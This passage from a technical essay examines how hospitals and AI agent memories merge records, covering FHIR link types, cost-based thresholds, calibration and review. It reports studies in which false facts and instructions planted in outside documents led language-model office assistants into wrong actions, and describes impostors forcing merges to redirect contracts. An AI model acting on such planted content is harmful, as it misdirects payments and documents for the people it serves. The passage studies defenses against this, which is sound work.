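Correct merges can also be risky in the middle of treatment. For *Duplicate Medical Records in the Inpatient Setting, Perceptions and Experiences*, DeMey, Keniston and colleagues interviewed 15 nurses, doctors, pharmacists and other staff at University of Colorado Hospital, where up to 10% of inpatients may have duplicate records. Merging two records there could erase active orders, such as those for medicines, which staff then had to re-enter by hand. Some thought losing an order was more dangerous than leaving the duplicate alone. The interviews can't show whether they were right, but they suggest waiting to merge until the patient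 has fewer active orders.

Leaving duplicates in place costs money too. *Evaluation of real-world referential and probabilistic patient matching* (2022) cites research at a Dallas children's hospital that put the average cost at nearly $100 per duplicate, and at more than $1,100 when the duplicate led to a repeated test or delayed treatment. These figures don't include the cost of separating an overlay.

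Published figures on reviewers' workload are scarce. In Luxembourg, two operators check identities every day for the national patient index, and only they may resolve problems with it, according to *Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*. In a system with a million records, if 5% were duplicates and each took ten minutes to review, one person would need about four years of full-time work to clear the backlog. The veterans' procedure would take longer because it can require several reviewers for each pair.

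### When the other patient is an impostor

In the example, Elena and Teresa each have a record to which staff can return their data. In medical identity theft, an impostor gets treatment using a victim's name and insurance details, and the hospital adds the resulting diagnoses and tests to the victim's record. As with financial identity theft, the software correctly matches the details to the victim. The impostor may have no record of their own to which staff can move the data.

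The World Privacy Forum's 2006 report *Medical Identity Theft* describes a victim who arrived for treatment and found that the blood type in her medical files had changed. In another case, someone used a stolen insurance card to obtain nearly $50,000 of care. Eva Velasquez, who runs the Identity Theft Resource Center, told Medical Xpress (2023) that most victims learn of the theft while trying to get on with their lives, for example when unpaid bills have gone to collections. Some can't get their prescriptions because their records contain someone else's data.

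Most of this evidence comes from individual cases, interviews with investigators and organizations that help victims. It shows what can happen, but not how often.

Repair is difficult even after the victim has proved the fraud. If a blood type was overwritten, the patient may need a new test, because deleting the false value doesn't restore the true one. A "do not link" file can't help if the impostor has no separate record to put in it. The Federal Trade Commission advises in *Medical Identity Theft* that victims have a right to see their records and have mistakes corrected, but correction doesn't always mean removal. The World Privacy Forum reported a case involving a Boston psychiatrist who used up a family's insurance benefits, in which a judge wrote that the false claims apparently couldn't be deleted and that, at most, a note could be added to them.

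Doctors may already have acted on a false entry, and if it is deleted, nobody can tell why they chose a particular treatment. Adding a note instead keeps the entry in the record, but the note protects the victim only if the next doctor reads it and it goes everywhere the false entry has gone.

### How health-data standards link and merge patients

Hospitals use different software, so they need a common way to tell one another that two records belong to the same patient. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a widely used standard for exchanging such data. Its publisher, HL7 (2025), defines four types of link between patient records:

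| Link | What it means | Are both records still in use? |
|---|---|---|
| See also | The other record has data about the same person, which may overlap or conflict. Both are equally valid. | Yes |
| Refer | This record is valid, but the other should be consulted for more information. | Yes |
| Replaced by | Nobody should use this record any longer. The link points to its replacement. | No, only the other one |
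| Replaces | This is the active record. The link points back to an inactive one that someone merged into it. | No, only this one |

With "see also", a hospital can connect two records without choosing between their contents. None of the four link types can record that two patients are different people. Bernhardt (2016) raised this gap in *Patient link negation*, a discussion among FHIR developers, and noted that systems also have to handle "the dreaded 'un-merge'". After separating Elena's record from Teresa's, a hospital would need its own list of such pairs to avoid merging them again.

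#### The merge operation

FHIR also has a draft operation for merging two patients. If the hospital used it to merge Teresa into Elena, the server would have to change every test result, prescription and visit that pointed to Teresa to point to Elena instead. A search for Teresa's test results would then find nothing. Teresa's record would become inactive, with a "replaced by" link, unless the server deleted it.

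HL7 recommends that the server record the merge. The server can optionally list every item it moved, which would help someone separate the patients later. Without the list or older versions of the data, the hospital would have both women's results under Elena's name and no simple way to tell them apart.

Other programs may miss what the merge changed. In HL7's example, a program looks for new results in March and again in June. If a merge takes place in April, the program can miss older results that now belong to the patient record that was kept. If the patients are later separated, a program that copied results after the merge could still hold a stranger's results. HL7 also notes that changing the references would invalidate digital signatures on some items, including audit records that staff might need to investigate the mistake.

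A newer draft, HL7's *Patient Merge* (2021), also lets the server merge or delete clinical data that appears in both records. This avoids listing the same test twice after a correct merge. But if Elena and Teresa had both received a flu vaccine on the same day, the server might keep only one entry, and separating the records later could leave one patient's record without the vaccination.

The merge operation is still experimental: the current version of FHIR, R5, lists it for trial use at maturity level 0, the lowest. The next version, R6, is still being voted on, and HL7's *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)* contains no trial-use material. The operation now appears in HL7's *Administrative Incubator* (2025), a separate draft for content that needs more review before it can become a settled part of the standard.

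The software company Health Samurai points out that FHIR has no operation for undoing a merge. The company's product saves a reference to the earlier version of every item that a merge changes or deletes. Staff could use these references to recover both records as they stood on March 3, but they would still have to decide who reported the penicillin allergy on March 20.

#### Linking instead of merging

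HL7's older messaging standard has a way to reverse a link between two patients' records. One message links the records and another unlinks them, and each patient's data should stay in a separate record throughout.

If the hospital had linked Elena and Teresa on March 3, the nurse could have put the allergy in Teresa's own record. Elena's doctor might still have seen it and changed the prescription, so staff would have to review that decision after removing the link. But they could leave the allergy where it was if the nurse had opened the right record.

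When the match is correct, linking makes daily work harder. The staff DeMey and colleagues interviewed had to switch between two records for one patient and worried about missing something important. Software could show both records on one screen and label each entry with its source record, so the hospital could still separate the patients if the match turned out to be wrong.

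## Which merge policies are safer

Separating two patients' records can take far longer than merging them, so it makes sense to accept some duplicates to avoid false merges. How many to accept depends on how much harm and extra work each kind of error causes.

### A threshold based on cost

Suppose that two records describe the same person with probability *p*, that a false merge costs *C*, and that a false split costs *S*. Merging does harm only if the records belong to different people, so its average cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Keeping the records apart does harm only if they belong to one person, so its average cost is *p* × *S*. Merging is cheaper when

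*p* > *C* / (*C* + *S*).

If a false merge and a false split are equally harmful, the software should merge whenever the probability of a match is above 0.5. If a false merge is 20 times as harmful as a false split, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.952.

Binette and Steorts trace this approach to a 1968 paper by Tepping, who also assigned a cost to leaving a pair as a "possible link". Suppose a false merge costs the studio $100, a false split $5 and a review $1, and the reviewer is always right. Review is then the cheapest choice when the probability of a match is between 0.20 (1/5) and 0.99 (1 − 1/100). The threshold for automatic merging rises from 0.952 to 0.99 because the software can now send a doubtful pair to review for $1 instead of merging it. If a review cost more than $4.76, it would never be worthwhile.

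The right value of *C* depends on what the agent does with the record. A false merge may do much more harm when the agent is making a payment than when it is writing a briefing. Software that merges records as it stores them does so before it receives the requests that will use them, so a developer should base *C* on the most harmful thing the agent can do without asking for permission.

A high threshold reduces accidental false merges but increases false splits. It doesn't stop an imitator, because copied details make the software's estimate of *p* wrong.

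### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule needs a probability, but most memory software produces a similarity score. Neo4j warns that its thresholds are "score cutoffs, not guaranteed precision percentages". As the voter rolls show, two records with a common name can score high and still be unlikely to match.

Scores are calibrated if they agree with the actual share of matches. For example, 50% to 60% of the pairs with scores from 0.5 to 0.6 should match. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena et al., 2025) tested a small language model, RoBERTa, on six datasets of products, songs, citations and companies. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy ranged from 0.004 to 0.055.

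Those averages look good because most scores were close to 0 or 1, and most of those were right. But for one set of products, the gap in the worst range of scores was 0.93. Few pairs fell in such ranges, so that figure is noisy, but a merge threshold could easily lie in one. Temperature scaling, which makes all scores more or less extreme by a single adjustable amount, reduced the average gap by up to 24%, but the worst gap for those products was still 0.85.

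Isotonic regression is more flexible. It uses labeled pairs to fit a curve that converts scores to match rates and never falls as the score rises. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) applied it to fuzzylink, a program that matches records with help from a large language model. When fuzzylink matched names in six languages to their English forms, isotonic regression reduced the average gap between scores and match rates from 0.25 to 0.01. The matches stayed the same, so calibration can show that a match is doubtful but can't find a better one.

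A developer could calibrate an agent's memory in four steps:

1. Sample pairs from the whole range of scores, with extra pairs near the likely threshold.
2. Have people label each pair as a match or not, using evidence the software didn't have where possible.
3. Calculate the share of matches in each range of scores.
4. Allow automatic merging only in ranges where that share is above *C* / (*C* + *S*).

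If 150 of 200 pairs scoring between 0.90 and 0.92 are matches, a pair in that range has a probability of about 0.75 of being a match. If the software requires a probability of at least 0.952, it should not merge these pairs, although Neo4j's default settings would. Strict thresholds need large samples. If 61 sampled pairs contain no false match, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than one in 20 matches is false. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is false would take about 3,000 pairs without an error.

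Tepping's method can make better use of the labeling. It groups pairs by which fields agree, so four fields make 16 groups, and estimates each group's match rate from a labeled sample. The developer then subdivides the groups where errors do the most harm. For instance, pairs that agree on name but not employer could be split by whether the name is common or rare.

Calibration also goes out of date. When Dasanaike searched for 1,000 voters, the top match was correct 99.9% of the time among 10,000 records but 97.6% among a million. Lovén and colleagues found that a threshold tuned for one embedding model didn't work for another. An operator should repeat the labeling as the memory grows and whenever the embedding model changes.

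Lovén and colleagues also tested a check for contradictions before merging. They used 104 pairs of claims, 78 of which should have stayed separate. Using similarity alone falsely merged seven of those 78, and adding a model that detects contradictions reduced this to one. The check may help less with people, because claims about two people with the same name needn't contradict each other. "Maya Chen works at Northgate" and "Maya Chen works at Calder" could describe two women or one woman with two jobs.

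### How much work a review band creates

A memory with 10,000 entities has about 50 million possible pairs. If the software wrongly matches one in 100,000, it produces about 500 wrong pairs. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 83 hours. With 100,000 entities, the same error rate would produce about 50,000 wrong pairs, which would take four years of full-time work to review.

The reviewer's work continues after the first clean-up. In the memory of 10,000 entities, every ten new ones add about 100,000 comparisons and so one more wrong pair to review, in addition to any genuine duplicates. Blocking reduces the number of comparisons but may not reduce the reviewer's work much, because it keeps the pairs that look alike.

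A reviewer needs more than two names and a score to decide on a merge. Neo4j recommends comparing descriptions, sources, identifiers and relationships. It also warns that two missing identifiers don't count as agreement, and that identifiers are comparable only if they come from the same system. For Maya and M. Chen, the reviewer should see the original messages, the account that sent each one, and any facts that conflict. It would also help to see what the merge would change, such as which address the agent would use and who could read Northgate's terms.

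The reviewer also needs a "can't tell" option, which leaves the records separate. If the reviewer answers "different people", the software should save that answer, as the veterans' hospitals do, so that the pair doesn't come up for review again.

Neo4j points out that the review queue could be short because the software missed likely duplicates or merged too many pairs automatically. An attacker could also send many near-matches to keep the reviewer busy.

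### Confirmation from someone other than the writer

A safer rule is to merge only on an identifier that someone other than the message's writer has confirmed. The identifier could be a user ID from the workspace's login system, or an email address whose owner has replied to a message sent there. Copying Maya's name, employer and job title from a website would not be enough to trigger a merge. The rule would fail if someone took over her account, and it can't separate two people who share a mailbox.

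Several messages that agree may all repeat one source. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a stricter test that counts two claims as independent only if they share no original source. An email, a summary of it and a note about the summary would count as one source. Someone with two email accounts could still pass the test by sending the same claim from both, unless the developer also limits which sources count.

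*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested three common reasons for accepting a claim: agreement between sources, consistency with stored facts, and the authority of the source. Each one let some falsehoods reach an agent's answers.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured the drawbacks of confirmation. Six language models each worked through 60 simulated sessions as an office assistant that paid invoices and sent reports. Across five runs, each model faced 150 false facts or instructions planted in outside documents. With no defense, the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 93% for Llama 4 Maverick.

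Motwani then had the software block any action based on an outside fact until a simulated user approved it. When that user wrongly approved one false fact in ten, no planted item succeeded with five of the models, and about 5% succeeded with Llama. When the user approved half of the false facts, 15% succeeded with Llama, so the protection depends on the user reading the requests.

Without an attacker, the models completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% before. Each of the 15 genuine outside facts needed one exchange with the user, which affected 15 of 105 requests (14%). The software then stored the answer as the user's statement, and the agent never had to ask about that fact again. The number of these exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent relies on, not how many requests it handles.

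A real user would probably do worse than the simulated one, who always knew the right answer. A user who is asked for a supplier's bank details might copy them from the fraudulent email. The planted texts were also simple and weren't tailored to the defense. Motwani tested confirmation for facts, not merges, but a developer could also require it before joining two people's records.

### No merging between users or groups

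A memory system can block merges between records that belong to different users, clients or access groups. In the system by Lovén and colleagues, each claim's key includes its scope, such as a legal jurisdiction. If the EU and US offices store the same sentence, the software records that the two are related but keeps them separate.

This would stop a false merge from carrying Northgate's confidential terms into a search limited to Calder's material. It would also stop a writer in one group from forcing a merge in another. It would not stop the system from confusing two people with the same name in the same group, or stop a dishonest member of that group from forcing a merge within it.

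The drawback is that useful knowledge stays divided. The loss should be smaller than when Fei and colleagues rejected everything the other speaker wrote, because an agent with access to both groups could still search both. The records could also be linked, with the link visible only to people who may read both.

### Links that keep both records

The database company SurrealDB uses a cautious merge rule in its agent memory. Its *Reconciliation and supersession* explains that the software attaches new information to an existing entity only if the type and normalized name match exactly. "Matt" and "Matthew Cauldwell" therefore become two entities. A program can connect them with a "same_as" relation, but each keeps its own facts and searches return them separately. A duplicate check reports pairs with a similarity of at least 0.95 and leaves the decision to the operator.

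If a "same_as" link turns out to be wrong, the operator can remove it without sorting the facts by owner. Any contract the agent sent because of the link would still need attention.

The rule protects only people who already have separate records. Two women called Maya Chen in the same scope would have the same type and name, so SurrealDB's software would presumably put them on one record. If the second woman's employer then replaced the first's, the old value would stay in the history with an end date. An operator could recover it, but answers about the first woman's current employer would be wrong.

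Even if the database links two records instead of merging them, an agent that treats "same_as" as permission to combine everything can make the same mistakes as after a merge. Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish links that help a search find related material from links that assert identity. The software can add a search link between Maya and M. Chen without treating them as one person.

Linking two records instead of merging them doesn't prevent attacks by itself. A connected tool that can write relations could add a false "same_as" link, so the link should need the same confirmation as a merge before the agent acts on it. Keeping both records also gives the agent more to read, and it may miss facts if it opens only one.

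### Deciding who is who when a question arrives

A memory can also store mentions separately and group them only when a question requires it. Bhattacharya and Getoor (2007), in *Query-time Entity Resolution*, developed this approach for databases of scientific papers. Their software collects the records with names similar to the one in the question, then the records connected to those, and decides together which of them refer to the same entity.

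In one example, a search for "W. Wang" returns papers by two people with that name. Each has a co-author called C. Chen, but the C. Chens are also two different people. Until the software distinguishes them, the shared co-author name looks like evidence that the two W. Wangs are the same person.

The researchers tested 75 ambiguous names in a collection of physics papers and the 100 most frequent names in a collection of biology papers. Judging each pair of records by its own details gave an average F1 of 0.72 for physics and 0.70 for biology. Resolving connected records together raised the averages to 0.97 and 0.82. For physics, simply comparing co-authors' names was enough to reach 0.96.

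The full method took 1.4 seconds per question on the physics papers but 607 seconds on the biology papers, which had more than 800,000 author mentions. Following only the most informative connections reduced this to 31 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy. An agent's memory may be much smaller, but even a few seconds would be noticeable if the agent had to resolve several people for each request.

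Waiting also allows a different threshold for each question. When the researchers resolved all the physics papers at once with the best single threshold, F1 was 0.98 overall but only 0.87 for the 75 ambiguous names. With the best threshold for each name, it was 0.97. They chose all these thresholds knowing the right answers, so an agent couldn't expect to do as well.

An agent could also vary the threshold by action, accepting a probable match for a briefing but requiring near certainty before sending a contract. Later messages could correct an earlier mistake if the agent hadn't saved its conclusion as a new fact. However, the agent could answer the same question differently on different days, and an attacker's message would still count as evidence unless another rule excluded it.

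### Sources for every fact and merge

*SodaMem* (Wan, Wu and Lyu, 2026) describes a memory that rejects any extracted fact unless its supporting text appears in the original message. In the best of three runs, it correctly answered 92.8% of the questions in a version of LongMemEval, for about $0.0016 per question. The same language model answered the questions and graded the answers, so the score may be too high, but the rule evidently didn't prevent good recall.

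This check can stop a language model from inventing Maya's move to Calder, but it can't stop a person from doing so, because the false statement appears in their message. It is safer to store the statement as a claim, such as "a caller said that Maya has moved". In *Ground Truth First* (2026), an agent whose memory recorded other people's statements as claims never asserted one as fact in 42 trials.

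Recording the source is not enough if the software ignores it. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) found that using a source's trust level only to adjust the ranking was statistically no better than having no defense. A filter that looked for harmful content missed all 360 false memories. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), attackers can also exploit a system that judges trust from the text, because a confident falsehood gets a high score. The paper proposes never trusting a claim more than its source.

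Motwani also showed the models a trust label without enforcing it. This lowered the success rate of planted items to 0% or 1% for four models, but only to 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama. A developer who relies on labels alone would have to retest them whenever the model changes.

Merging can undo the benefit of trust labels. When Motwani's software combined a user's statement with an untrusted note on the same subject, the new entry received the lower trust level. Careful models then asked the user about things the user had already told them, as in 55 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 130 questions. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate solved the problem, which supports storing a trust level for each fact instead of one for the whole person.

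Storing sources also makes it possible to repair memory. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted item. Between 67% and 93% of the planted items that the agent had saved remained in memory without stored sources, and none remained with them. Each source label covered a whole session, though, so withdrawing a document would also have removed genuine facts from the same session. Motwani didn't measure how many.

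### Limits on what one writer can change

A memory can limit each writer's influence without rejecting what they write. Fei and colleagues capped each writer's share of the link weight leaving any entity at a quarter. With no attack, the cap lowered the share of needed records found by about two percentage points. It helped against some attacks but not against links to a single wrong record, where a correct record stayed in the top five for 50.7% of questions with the cap and 50.5% without it.

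Their own-records rule ignores links that don't touch the writer's own records. It suggests a similar limit for merging, where one writer's evidence alone should not be enough to join two records that other people wrote. A stranger's email could then suggest that M. Chen is Maya but couldn't combine what the studio's staff had stored about them. This limit would sometimes delay a correct merge, and it would fail if the stranger could open a second account and use it to support the same claim.

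### Two people called Maya Chen

Suppose the studio's shared workspace has a record of Maya Chen at Northgate Labs, and three messages arrive:

- A colleague writes that Maya Chen at Calder Freight needs a contract. This is a different woman with the same name.
- A stranger writes as Maya Chen, mentions her work at Northgate and gives a false address for her contracts.
- The real Maya of Northgate writes from her personal email address, also mentions Northgate and asks the studio to send her contracts there.

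#### Score, review and merge

This policy uses calibrated probabilities, requires review from 0.20 up to 0.99, and merges records automatically at 0.99 or above. After a merge, the newer address replaces the older one. The calculation here assumes prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and uses the voter example's ratio of 9,500 for a matching full name. It also assumes that two records list the same employer 80% of the time if they belong to one person and 2% of the time if they belong to different people.

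In the colleague's message, the name agrees but the employer doesn't. The odds of a match are 9.5 × 0.20/0.98, or 1.9 to 1, a probability of 0.66. The pair goes to a reviewer, who can ask the colleague and keep the two women's records separate.

The stranger's message matches on both name and employer. The odds of a match are 9.5 × 0.80/0.02, or 380 to 1, which is a probability of 0.997. The software merges the message automatically, and the false address replaces the real one. The real Maya's message gets the same score, so the policy handles the honest coincidence well but can't distinguish Maya from her imitator.

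#### Keep apart until confirmed

Under a safer policy, the software attaches a message to a person only through a confirmed identifier. Otherwise it creates a separate record that includes the message's source and a link to the person's record marked "possibly the same". The agent can send contracts only to confirmed addresses.

The colleague's message leads to a second record for a Maya Chen. When the owner says "Send Maya Chen the contract", the agent asks which one. For each of the other two messages, it writes to the Northgate address it already had to ask whether Maya sent the message. She says she sent only the one from her personal address, so the software links that address to her record and records that the stranger is someone else.

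The studio has to answer one question and Maya two. Until Maya replies, the agent may overlook what she wrote from her personal address. The check fails if an attacker controls her Northgate mailbox.

#### Group the messages when someone asks

This policy stores all three messages separately and compares names, employers and shared contacts for each request. It includes a message in a briefing if the probability of a match is at least 0.5, and it labels every statement with its sender. It sends a contract only if that probability is at least 0.99 and someone other than the sender has confirmed the address.

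The colleague's message mentions Calder, and perhaps other people there, which should help separate the two women. But if the only evidence is the name and employer, its probability of 0.66 is high enough to put it in a briefing about Maya of Northgate. The stranger's message would appear there too. The owner could notice both problems from the labels, and neither message could redirect a contract without confirmation.

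Keeping records separate until someone confirms that they match looks safest for a shared workspace where the agent can send documents or money. Grouping records when a request arrives gives fuller briefings but relies on the reader to notice doubtful statements. These outcomes follow from the rules and the assumed figures, not from an experiment.

### Policies and failures compared

In the table, M marks an effect that researchers measured and I marks one inferred from how the policy works.

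| Policy | Accidental false merge | False split | Forced merge | False fact or misleading link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based threshold with calibrated scores | Fewer (I) | More (I) | Doesn't stop a good copy (I) | No protection (I) |
| Contradiction check before merging | Fewer for claims: 1 in 78 pairs instead of 7 (M) | More if a person's details have changed (I) | Little protection (I) | Can flag a conflict but not settle it (I) |
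| Review band | Fewer if reviewers have enough evidence (I) | Fewer (I) | Misses a good copy (I) | No protection (I) |
| Confirmation by someone other than the writer | Fewer (I) | More until someone confirms (I) | Stops copied public details (I) | At most 5% of planted items succeeded when the user approved one false fact in ten (M) |
| No merging between groups | None between groups (I) | More between groups (I) | Possible only within a group (I) | Still possible within a group (I) |
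| Links that keep both records | Easier to undo (I) | The agent may read only one record (I) | Easier to undo (I) | No protection (I) |
| Resolution at query time | Better overall accuracy for scientific authors (M) | Included in the same accuracy score (M) | No protection without other rules (I) | No protection without other rules (I) |
| Sources for every fact and merge | Easier to undo (I) | No direct effect (I) | Easier to undo (I) | Withdrawing the source removed every planted item (M) |
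| Limits on each writer | Little effect (I) | Some correct merges wait longer (I) | Harder with only one account (I) | The own-records rule stopped all misdirected payments (M); false facts can remain (I) |
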